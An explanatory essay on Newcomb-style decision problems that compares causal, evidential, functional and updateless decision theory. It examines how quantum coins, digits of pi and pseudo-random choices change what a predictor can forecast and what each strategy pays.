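# Physical randomness and logical uncertainty in decision problems with predictors

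## What can make a choice, a coin or a prediction uncertain?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know what each act will lead to. Some of its problems add a predictor, a being or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. Much of the literature calls this predictor Omega. Philosophers use these problems to test rival theories of rational choice, because theories that agree about most everyday decisions recommend different choices here.

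Nearly every decision problem with a predictor leaves something uncertain. The agent may toss a coin to decide, the predictor may make mistakes, or the scenario may depend on a coin toss. Problem statements often assign a probability, such as 50%, without specifying the source of the uncertainty. The source could be a quantum event that nobody can foresee, or a digit of pi that nobody present has worked out but a laptop could compute in seconds.

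### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem of this family, in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The contents can no longer change, and the agent knows all of this.

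| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions that most versions of Newcomb's problem leave unstated. The predictor is physical and does not see the future. It predicts one-boxers and two-boxers correctly with the same probability, R. Nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of R, whichever act she supposes she takes.

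Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If p is her probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more because neither act can alter p. Under CDT, she should therefore take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on that act. The expected value of one-boxing is R × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. With a 99% predictor, these are $990,000 and $11,000. Under EDT, she should take one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

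In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes that EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who actually do a, while CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a.

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. She and the predictor's model of her are like two calculators working on the same sum. Neither calculator influences the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 if they work properly. A logical dependence is a link of this kind between two things that reflect the output of one calculation. An FDT agent takes one box because the forecast would have been different if her procedure had produced a different output.

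Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, even after she learns which case she is in. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every situation she may meet. In Newcomb's problem, she sees nothing beforehand that bears on the prediction, so her policy amounts to a single act, which under UDT is taking one box.

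*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that UDT also needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact, or the output of a fixed program, were different. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory formal account of these, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed them as an open problem.

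There is no consensus on which theory is right. Neal defends two-boxing against any predictor that people could build today. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts, because an agent who cannot tell whether she is the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. So how the predictor works can matter even to a defender of CDT.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a stranger offers an even-odds bet on a yes/no question. The person betting could give "yes" a 50% chance on each of four such questions.

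Physical chance is unpredictability that remains however much anyone knows and computes beforehand. The usual example is a quantum measurement with two equally likely results. Once the measurement is made, anyone can read the result. Whether quantum events are chancy in this strong sense is disputed. A 50/50 event of this type is called a physical coin here.

If a coin has already been tossed and lies under a cup, the uncertainty about it is ordinary ignorance of a settled fact. Lifting the cup would remove that uncertainty, but thinking would not, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* about a toss that nobody in the room saw. A coin still in the air is harder to classify. *Logical Uncertainty*, a short Alignment Forum reference entry, treats its outcome as settled too, because given the air currents and the muscles of the hand, the side that lost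 had no chance of winning. If so, the uncertainty in most real coin tosses comes from ignorance of the starting conditions, not from physical randomness.

The third bet is on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd. The bettor's uncertainty is logical, because the answer follows from the definition of pi, which she knows, but she has not computed it. She could remove the uncertainty by running a short program, without observing anything new about the world. The probability she assigns measures her doubt about a sentence whose truth she has not calculated. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) stresses that a probability of this sort does not describe a random variable. A logical coin is a yes/no mathematical fact to which a reasoner assigns probability one half because she has not calculated the answer.

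The last bet is on the next bit from a random-number program. The program takes a starting number, the seed, and repeatedly applies fixed arithmetic to it. Its output is pseudo-random, meaning it looks random to anyone who cannot repeat the calculation. A person with the program and the seed can find the next bit by running the program, and until she does, her uncertainty is purely logical. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same state of mind, in which one knows a program and its language but not its output. A person with only the program also doesn't know the seed, a fact about the world that she could read off the machine. If the seed is short and she has seen some earlier output, she can recover the seed by trying every possibility. For a person with neither the program nor the seed, the next bit may be as hard to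 guess as the quantum measurement.

The program shows that "random" can describe a relation between a process and an observer. The agent may be unable to predict a string of bits that a predictor with a copy of the seed can compute exactly.

### Why a digit of pi strains probability theory

Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and so to every theorem. This rules out a credence of 50% in the digit of pi, but not a credence of 50% that the coin under the cup shows heads. The theory also requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.

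Suppose the millionth digit is odd. Then "the digit is odd" is a theorem, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, as does every other statement. An agent who obeys the rules must therefore be as sure that the digit is odd as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is even, her credence in "odd" must be 0 by the same reasoning. She may not answer 50% in either case, and she has to know whether the digit is odd before she can hold a permissible credence. Garrabrant and colleagues give this argument for the 87,653rd digit in *Logical Induction*, and trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

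More computing power does not solve the general problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich system of mathematics. Any reasoner that runs on a real machine will therefore assign some probabilities that are inconsistent.

The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the millionth digit is odd. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket if it is odd and sells it if it is even, and gains 50 cents in either case. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in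 arguing that only an agent who knows every logical fact could avoid losing to every such bookmaker.

A bookmaker who has already seen how the coin landed makes the same profit. The traditional test does not count this against the agent, because everything she knew was consistent with the coin landing the other way, in which case the bookmaker would have lost the bet. This defense is not available for the digit, since any other value would lead to a contradiction.

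One forum post, *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, argues that the difference between uncertainty about a coin and uncertainty about pi should matter very little. A device for seeing through the cup would reveal the coin but not help with pi, a fast computer would do the reverse, and in each case the 50% reflects a person's limited means. A commenter suggests a simple repair, requiring probability 1 only for the truths that the agent actually knows.

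For a single bet, the post seems right. The Alignment Forum entry's argument against the 50% fails. According to the entry, a false statement implies anything, so the wrong parity implies that the bettor wins $1 billion, and because she gives that parity a probability of one half, she should pay $500 million to play. But she can derive the billion only by refuting one of the two parities, after which she no longer gives that parity a probability of one half.

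The difficulty is more serious when an agent has to combine one credence with others. To find the probability of an event given that the coin fell heads, the agent looks at the possible worlds in which it did. Other commenters on the post object that a digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so it is unclear what to look at when supposing it were different. They also observe that an agent's logical credences change as it reasons, whereas it can usually decide when to make a new observation. Both points matter in problems with predictors, where the agent often has to ask what the predictor would have done if the digit had been even.

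There are good practical grounds for betting at even odds on whether the digit is odd. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that, under the theory, a person who bets on a remote digit of pi must compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. A bettor who doesn't compute the digit can still use what she knows about digits in general. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner gives about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7, if she has no quick way to predict it. Five of the ten digits are odd, so she gives 50% to the claim that the digit is odd. Suppose she bets on a thousand digits that she has no special information about, buying tickets that each pay $1 if the digit is odd. At 60 cents a ticket, she will spend $600 and collect about $500. At 50 cents, she will roughly break even.

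*Logical Induction* turns this thought into a weaker test of rationality. The test treats credences as prices, and they pass if no trading strategy that a computer can generate quickly earns unlimited profits from them at limited risk. A reasoner can lose a bet to the bookmaker who has done a long calculation to find one digit and still pass. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method can pass, but they call their algorithm impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how soon. The result therefore supports credences near 50% for hard digits in general, but it does not determine the right credence for the millionth digit at a particular time.

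### Three places where uncertainty can enter

In a problem with a predictor, any of these kinds of uncertainty may affect the agent's choice, the predictor's error, or the coin in the story. What the agent should do may depend on which of the three it affects, even when the probabilities are the same.

Neal gives an example with two predictors, each right 80% of the time. The first predicts agents who never randomise, and EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. The second reads every agent's intentions perfectly, but all the agents randomise, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. It forecasts each agent's likelier act, so it is also right 80% of the time. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is in the box. If her randomising device then selects two-boxing, she gets $1,001,000. Her final act is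 no evidence about what is in the box, because the uncertainty lies in her choice and the predictor has made no error about her intentions.

**The agent's choice.** An agent can let a quantum device decide for her. She can also use what Neal calls mental randomising, such as taking one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She does not know the result until she adds them up, but a predictor with her phone number and a good model of her would. Nozick ruled out randomising by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who tried it. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated.

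Even an agent who uses no randomizing device can be uncertain about her own choice. If her decision procedure is deterministic, its output is a logical fact that she is still computing as she deliberates. EDT depends on that uncertainty, since a probability conditional on an act is undefined if the act has probability 0. A small amount of physical randomness is a poor substitute for this uncertainty, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an agent that would take the best act only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Conditional on that act, the agent expects to be damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best act can look bad.

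A predictor can err because it lacks facts about the agent, lacks the time to finish running its model of her, or randomises. Neal says it must sometimes randomise to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the link between forecast and choice but does not destroy it. Their claim assumes that the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

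Neal considers predictors that only sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast whatever most members of the category have done. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a merely statistical link gives the agent a reason to act. In their example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and an FDT agent smokes. A category-based predictor seems closer to the lesion than to the second calculator, so FDT might well recommend taking both boxes against it, even though it recommends taking only one against an equally accurate predictor that models the agent's reasoning.

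In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays those who would have handed the money over. With a physical coin, both outcomes were possible when the predictor set up the game, but with a logical coin, only one ever was. A predictor with enough computing power could have known the logical coin's outcome before making the offer.

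## What happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent lets a quantum coin decide?

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem sets a device to measure a quantum event and show "one box" with probability q and "two boxes" otherwise, and she does whatever it shows. The predictor may know q and everything else about her except the result of the measurement, which it cannot foresee. It has to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the measurement.

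The coin limits the predictor's accuracy. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, a forecast of one-boxing is right with probability q, and a forecast of two-boxing is right with probability 1 − q. Choosing the forecast at random gives an accuracy between the two, so the predictor's accuracy can't exceed the larger of q and 1 − q. At q = 0.75, even an ideal predictor is wrong a quarter of the time, and at q = 0.5 it is right half the time whatever it forecasts. A predictor with a 99% record must have faced very few agents who used such a coin, except with q close to 0 or 1.

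The agent's expected payoff has two parts. The transparent box contributes $1,000(1 − q), because she takes it only when the device shows "two boxes", which has probability 1 − q. The opaque box contributes $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor filled it. Lowering q can add at most $1,000 to the first part, so the payoff depends mainly on how the predictor responds to q. It might predict the more likely act and fill the box whenever q is above one half. It might fill the box with probability q. Or it might penalise randomising by leaving the box empty for anyone who uses a device.

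| Probability of one-boxing (q) | Predictor bets on the likelier act | Predictor matches the odds | Predictor penalises randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no device) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 | $250 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250,750 | $750 |
| 0 (no device) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

### A predictor that bets on the likelier act

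The narrator of the forum post *Cheating Omega* has a phone app that tosses quantum coins. He commits in advance to toss twice and to take both boxes only if he gets two tails. He therefore one-boxes with probability 0.75, and a predictor maximizing its accuracy has to forecast one-boxing and put the million in. Three of the four equally likely results pay $1,000,000 and the other pays $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,250, $250 more than he would get by always taking one box.

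For any q above one half, the same reasoning gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − q). This grows as q falls towards one half, but at one half the predictor no longer has a reason to fill the box. The gain over always one-boxing therefore approaches $500 but never reaches it. No value of q is best, since 0.501 beats 0.51 and 0.5001 beats both.

The gain is tiny compared with what the agent risks. If q falls just below one half, her expected payoff drops from about $1,000,500 to about $500. Even at q = 0.75, she gains on average only if using the device adds less than 1 in 4,000 to the chance that the predictor misjudges her and leaves the box empty.

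The post also tests the two-toss plan against predictors that make mistakes. One works out the best forecast, then reverses it if a hundred-sided quantum die lands on one particular number, so it is right 99% of the time about people who do not randomise. Against this predictor, the plan is worth $990,250, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Another predictor reverses 49.9% of its forecasts, so it is right about such people 50.1% of the time. The plan is then worth $501,250, one-boxing $501,000 and two-boxing $500,000. The plan's advantage over one-boxing stays at $250 because the predictor's reversals are independent of the narrator's tosses. Because he randomises, the "99%" predictor is right about the narrator only 74.5% of the time.

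### A predictor that matches the agent's odds

A student asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, why one couldn't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. Aaronson replied by supposing that a predictor who expects one-boxing with probability q also puts the million in the box with probability q. The filling of the box and the agent's toss are independent, so there are four cases:

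- The box is full and she takes one box, with probability q², for $1,000,000.
- The box is full and she takes both, with probability q(1 − q), for $1,001,000.
- The box is empty and she takes one box, with probability (1 − q)q, for nothing.
- The box is empty and she takes both, with probability (1 − q)², for $1,000.

Adding these up gives

1,000,000q² + 1,001,000q(1 − q) + 1,000(1 − q)² = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

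The right-hand side is linear in q. Each extra percentage point of probability of one-boxing adds $9,990, so the payoff is largest at q = 1. The two-toss plan, which gained $250 against a predictor that bets on the more likely act, now costs $249,750. Aaronson concludes that randomness does not change the fundamental nature of the paradox.

At q = 0.75, a predictor that matches the agent's odds is right 62.5% of the time, while one that always forecasts one-boxing is right 75% of the time. Matching still happens if the predictor simulates the agent once, gives the simulated agent a random device with the same setting, and copies the result. It can also come from the predictor's own ignorance. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), Omega infers from a large database the probability that an agent called Alice will one-box, then tosses a coin biased to that probability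 to decide whether to fill the box. Alice need not randomise in this version, because the probability describes what Omega has learned about her. The paper recovers the usual problem by letting Omega know her decision process and all its inputs, but that knowledge would not be enough if she used a quantum device to decide.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the matching rule that allows for error. The predictor reads the agent's q and forecasts one-boxing with probability q(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α measures its accuracy. At α = 1 it matches the agent's odds exactly, and at α = 0.5 it guesses. The boxes hold $10 and $1. The payoff is again a straight line in q, so one of the two unmixed choices is always at least as good as any mixture. One-boxing is best when α is above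 0.55, two-boxing is best when it is below, and at 0.55 every q pays the same. With the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold would be 0.5005, the same as EDT gives for agents who do not randomise.

Aryal and colleagues ran an artificial agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff, and it picked the best q at the accuracies they simulated. The agent already had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result confirms the arithmetic but gives no reason to prefer this rule to another. The predictor they call "perfect" (α = 1) is always right about the agent's policy, but if q = 0.5 it is right about the agent's act only half the time.

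Neal analyses a predictor that falls between matching and betting on the likelier act. It runs three simulations of the agent, each randomising separately with the same q, and predicts the majority choice. The box is then full with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. The expected payoff is highest when q is about 0.99983, where it is eight cents above $1,000,000. At that q, the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds 17 cents on average. She loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs her about eight cents on average. With five simulations, the maximum gain rises to just under $4. With a very large number, the majority nearly always matches the likelier act, and the gain approaches the $500 of *Cheating Omega*.

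Neal's agent may herself be one of the three simulations. If so, her choice may tip the majority and so affect what goes into the box. When Neal weighs this effect against the $1,000 the agent gives up by one-boxing if she is real, the two balance at exactly the same q. In this case CDT and EDT both support randomising, though it gains the agent almost no money.

A commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggests that Omega could instead entangle the box with the narrator's quantum coins, so that the box holds the million only if at least one coin lands heads. The narrator's plan would then average $750,250, just as it does against a predictor that matches his odds, and Omega would never be wrong. The post's author objects that the toss would then determine what is in the box. That seems right, because the problem depends on the contents being fixed before the agent acts. Without that condition, CDT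 would allow one-boxing.

### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

*Cheating Omega* concludes from its figures that Newcomb's problem with quantum dice is "not Newcomblike". It first considers a predictor that merely tosses a coin, and values two-boxing against it at $500,500, which is $500 more than one-boxing. It then notes that the quantum plan also gains up to $500, however good the predictor is, so the predictor's skill seems to make no difference.

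If the predictor guesses by tossing a fair coin, its forecast is independent of the agent's choice, so two-boxing always brings exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing and is worth $501,000 on average. Letting a quantum coin decide gains at most half of that extra $1,000.

The conclusion would fail even without the slip. Against a predictor that predicts the likelier act, an agent who moves from q = 0.75 to q = 0.25 sees her expected payoff fall from $1,000,250 to $750. The predictor no longer knows what she will do, but it still knows which act is likelier, and the million depends on that. Someone who would otherwise take both boxes gains nothing by using the device to take one box occasionally, and at q = 0.25 she expects $250 less than if she took both. The device raises the expected payoff only for an agent who is already disposed to take one box most of the time, and only if the predictor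 responds to which act is likelier. If the predictor instead matches her odds, the device doesn't raise her expected payoff at all.

The decision theories still disagree, but now about whether q should be 0 or slightly more than 0.5. Under CDT, an agent who sets the device after the predictor has left treats the contents of the box as fixed. Each percentage point of one-boxing then costs her $10, so she sets q to 0, which means taking both boxes. If choosing q counts as the act, EDT favours a q just above 0.5, and so do FDT and UDT, provided that the predictor models how she arrives at q.

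What the device does change is the evidence that each act provides. Neal labels as condition (k) his requirement that nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of R, the predictor's accuracy. Let C stand for the event that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and taking two, and B for everything the agent knows while she deliberates. The condition is that, by her own lights,

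Pr(C | A₁ and B) = Pr(C | A₂ and B) = R.

EDT's usual sums depend on this, because they use the same R for one-boxing and for two-boxing.

An agent who has set her own q knows something that breaks the condition, as Neal's two groups with q = 0.8 and q = 0.2 show. An outside observer who sees only the acts would find nothing unusual, since the predictor is right about 80% of one-boxers and about 80% of two-boxers. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 knows that the forecast was one box, so for her the prediction is certainly correct if she takes one box and certainly wrong if she takes both. Her plan has an expected value of $1,000,200, and the same calculation gives $800 for an agent in the other group.

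Her two conditional probabilities still average out to the right figure, since 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, (k′), which requires only that

Pr(C | B) = R.

Given everything the agent knows, including her q, her overall probability of a correct prediction must be R, but that probability may now differ between the two acts. Both of Neal's groups meet this condition. It is still demanding, because it holds only if everyone's q makes them equally predictable. If some agents chose a q of 0.8 and others chose 0.6, those who chose 0.6 would know that the predictor is right about them at most 60% of the time.

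The failure of condition (k) also creates a problem for the plan in *Cheating Omega*. Once the narrator is sure that the million is in the box, neither act is evidence about its contents, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. He then has a reason to take both even when the coin flips select one-boxing. But if he would ignore the coins, his chance of one-boxing was never 75%, and a predictor that reads his intentions well would have left the box empty. The plan therefore requires him to commit in advance to following the coins.

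### Should the agent be allowed to randomise?

Nozick bans randomising in the first endnote to his 1969 paper. The ban applies whenever the being predicts that the agent will "consciously randomize" her choice. Nozick's examples are flipping a coin and letting the choice depend on whether the next object she sees is blue. A good predictor might well foresee the object's colour, so the ban does not seem to depend on whether the method is truly unpredictable. It would cover pseudo-random devices as well as quantum ones.

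Under this rule, an agent who randomises can expect only $1,000(1 − q). At q = 0.75 that is $250, less than she would get by deciding to take both boxes. The rule protects the predictor's accuracy by giving everyone who knows the rule a strong reason not to randomise. If people randomised anyway, the predictor would be less accurate. For an agent who one-boxes with probability 0.75, it would be right only a quarter of the time, if an empty box counts as a prediction of two-boxing.

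The word "consciously" matters because a rule against all randomness may be impossible to satisfy. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposes such a rule, under which the box is empty unless the agent one-boxes with probability 1. Others reply that nobody could meet it, since there is always some chance that the agent will die before deciding or that an outside force will alter her choice. The commenter then lowers the requirement to 99.95%. An agent could still exploit this rule by setting her device to one-box with a probability just above the threshold, but she would gain less than 50 cents. In general, she can gain at most $1,000(1 − t) from a threshold t. A predictor that bets on the likelier act uses a threshold of one half.

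Neal objects that the ban is unmotivated, since people often randomise in games. He compares it to a rule that withholds the million from anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms, which everybody would think an odd thing to add to the problem.

Defenders of the ban reply that it keeps attention on the original puzzle. Several commenters on *Cheating Omega* tell its author that he changed the terms of the problem instead of beating Omega. One compares him to someone who solves the Prisoner's Dilemma by tunnelling through the wall with a spoon to overhear the other prisoner. The author answers that he stated his assumptions openly and that quantum random-number generators exist. A decision theory for real agents, including AI systems that might read each other's source code, should cover how to use them.

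Both sides have a point, because they want different things from the problem. A device that cuts the link between the act and the forecast is no use to someone asking whether to treat an act as evidence about a box already filled. The ban rules out such devices, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether it is fair to randomisers. But the predictor could instead match the agent's odds, without punishing anyone. Neal notes that EDT then recommends q = 1 and CDT recommends q = 0, so the original disagreement remains, although the predictor's accuracy can fall as low as one half.

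Neal thinks that most discussions can ignore randomisers, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer either one box or two, which leaves them no reason to toss a coin. This is true if the predictor matches the odds, but not quite true if it bets on the likelier act, because a convinced one-boxer can then gain up to $500 on average by randomising.

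## Must the randomness be fundamental, or only beyond the predictor's reach?

The quantum coins in *Cheating Omega* are unpredictable to everyone, but most ways of choosing at random are not. If an agent chooses by the digits of her phone number, as in Neal's example, or by a distant digit of pi, the result is already fixed.

Whether such a rule hides her choice depends on the predictor. Under the two-toss plan she takes both boxes one time in four, so a fair comparison needs a rule with the same odds. She could divide the sum of her phone digits by four and take both boxes only if the remainder is 3, as it is for about a quarter of phone numbers. Or she could pick two digits far into the decimal expansion of pi and take both boxes only if both are odd. The predictor knows her rule and makes whichever forecast is more likely to be right.

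If the predictor cannot do the calculation in time, it knows only that she is three times as likely to one-box as to two-box. It fills the box, and she expects $1,000,250, just as she would with the quantum coins. If the predictor can do the calculation, it knows which choice she will make. Before she calculates, she then has a 75% chance of getting $1,000,000 and a 25% chance of finding the box empty and getting only $1,000, so she expects $750,250.

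| How the agent decides | Predictor can do the calculation in time | Predictor cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Two quantum coins | Right 75% of the time; she expects $1,000,250 | Right 75% of the time; she expects $1,000,250 |
| Her phone number | Always right; she expects $750,250 | Right 75% of the time; she expects $1,000,250 |
| Two distant digits of pi | Always right; she expects $750,250 | Right 75% of the time; she expects $1,000,250 |

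Computing power removes logical uncertainty but not physical chance, so only the first row is the same in both columns. The phone number also involves ordinary ignorance, so even an immensely powerful computer belongs in the right-hand column until it learns the number.

A digit of pi works as well as a quantum coin against a predictor that can't calculate the digit. But the agent may not know whether her predictor can. Compared with taking one box, using the digits gains her $250 if the predictor can't calculate them and loses her $249,750 if it can. Using them is therefore better on average only if the chance that the predictor can calculate them is below 1 in 1,000.

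The two methods also differ across a group of agents. Each pair of quantum coins gives its own result, whereas a given pair of digits is the same for everybody. If a thousand agents used the same pair of digits, a predictor that couldn't calculate them would be either right about every agent or wrong about every agent. Its 75% accuracy is an average over agents who use different digits.

It is hard for an agent to make her choice unpredictable by basing it on a calculation, because she has to finish the calculation before she chooses. If she can do it while she stands in front of the boxes, a predictor with a similar machine and similar time could have done it beforehand, provided it foresaw which calculation she would pick. She therefore needs either more computing power than the predictor or a calculation that it would not foresee her picking.

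### Does an accurate predictor have to copy the agent?

Aaronson argues that a good enough predictor would think of everything an agent could. In his blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), he imagines an agent whose thoughts wander from the boxes to an irritating summer-camp counsellor and some hidden candy bars. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

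Since she might use any memory at all, nobody can say in advance which facts about her will matter. A predictor that is right however she decides must therefore be able to predict everything else about her as well. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with the complete problems of computer science, where a method for solving one of them would suffice to solve every other problem in its class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, the predictor's model of the agent is a second copy of her. (He concludes that she should take one box, because she may be the copy.)

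If he is right, neither the phone number nor the camp counsellor offers protection, because the copy would do the same sum or count the same letters. A quantum measurement would still offer protection, because a copy that repeated it could get a different result.

Aaronson's conclusion depends partly on his definition. When a commenter doubts that prediction requires a complete emulation, he replies that he is defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour. The commenter answers that the predictor only has to forecast which box she picks, and that a small part of her brain might be enough. Another commenter points out that people have limited powers of calculation and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. A further objection is that if Aaronson's argument became well known, the predictor would only need to check whether a person had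 heard of it and accepted it.

A predictor needs much less than a copy of a person to be moderately accurate. When a student made this point in his lecture, Aaronson agreed and cited a small program he had written for a class at Berkeley. People typed "f" or "d" as unpredictably as they could, and the program guessed the next key from patterns in what they had typed. It was right between 70% and 80% of the time, mostly because people alternate too often when they try to be random. One student, who said that he "just used his free will", held it to 50%, but Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked.

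In Newcomb's problem, 70% accuracy is more than enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, since EDT then values one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $301,000. However, the program had a long run of earlier keystrokes to learn from, while an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses only once. A typist who had memorised a few hundred digits of pi, and pressed "f" for the odd ones, would probably also have kept the program's accuracy to about 50%. Acting on a whim is a poor source of randomness, and even a simple calculation can work much better against a predictor that doesn't test for it.

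According to Neal, a predictor can do reasonably well by sorting people into categories, and better with more categories. To reach something like 99.99% accuracy, though, he thinks it would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, along with the room they sit in, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory surfaces while they deliberate, or on whether their pencil breaks mid-calculation.

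Even then, the whole person may not need to be copied. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma depends on a second instance of the agent's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than her mind. It is far easier to find someone who would make the same choice than someone who would make the same drawing. This seems right for an agent who only weighs the payoffs. If she also considers her memory of the camp counsellor, her decision algorithm has to include that memory, and more must be copied.

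Aaronson's argument is therefore strongest for a predictor that must be right about anyone, however they decide. A long record of correct forecasts is weaker evidence that the predictor has a copy of the person, because it may have succeeded only because few people decided by counting letters.

### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Early commenters on the blog post objected that quantum mechanics makes exact prediction impossible. Aaronson replied that a predictor who knew the quantum state of the agent's brain could still match the probabilities of her choices, but he conceded that the predictor might be unable to learn that state. No physical process can duplicate an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and measuring such a state generally disturbs it.

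A predictor can know the exact odds of a quantum coin, but it may not even know the odds when the uncertainty comes from an unknown state inside the agent's brain.

Aaronson built a theory of freedom on this possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He calls a system free in the "Knightian" sense if nothing an outside observer could learn determines what it will do, or even the probabilities. The term comes from economics, where it describes uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as probabilities. A radioactive atom is not free in this sense, because physicists can calculate its chance of decaying in the next minute. Aaronson thinks the weather probably isn't either, since forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated odds for it.

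Aaronson proposes that this freedom comes from the initial state of the universe. In his picture, some quantum bits, which he calls freebits, have carried unknown states since the universe began. Nobody could have measured them without destroying the information, and the brain sometimes amplifies one into a difference in behaviour. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. It would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as digital computers with random-number generators attached.

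How much a predictor would have to know about a brain is an open empirical question. In the lecture, Aaronson asks whether the relevant information is in large-scale features such as the strengths of connections between neurons, which a predictor could presumably copy, or in microscopic quantum states, which it could not. Neal guesses that coarse measurements would be enough to simulate a conscious person very like the original, but that for some people the simulation would quite often choose differently. He adds that the difficulty disappears for artificial agents on ordinary digital computers, because engineers design those machines so that their contents can be copied. A predictor could run a duplicate in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast, unless the program took its decision from an external quantum device.

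Knightian freedom would not obviously make the agent richer. The predictors in the previous section all knew q, her probability of one-boxing, or at least responded to it. Without a reliable q, a predictor could neither match her odds nor bet on her more likely choice. If it filled the box only when it had good grounds to expect one-boxing, it would leave the box empty, and she would get at most $1,000. A person might also have Knightian freedom in many decisions and still be entirely predictable when a million dollars is at stake.

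### Does the interpretation of quantum mechanics matter?

Physicists disagree about what happens in a quantum measurement, and some accounts involve no chance. On those accounts the result might seem predictable, which would cast doubt on the first row of the table.

Under the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. An agent who tosses two quantum coins therefore ends up in four equally weighted branches. The predictor filled the box before the branching, so its contents are the same in all four.

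A predictor that could calculate the whole quantum future would know in advance that all four results would happen. This would not help it, because it has only one box to fill and can't fill it differently for each branch. Its forecast is wrong in one of the four branches, and the average payoff over the branches is still $1,000,250. Whether a person should treat that average like an ordinary expected payoff is a general dispute about many worlds that applies equally to any quantum lottery.

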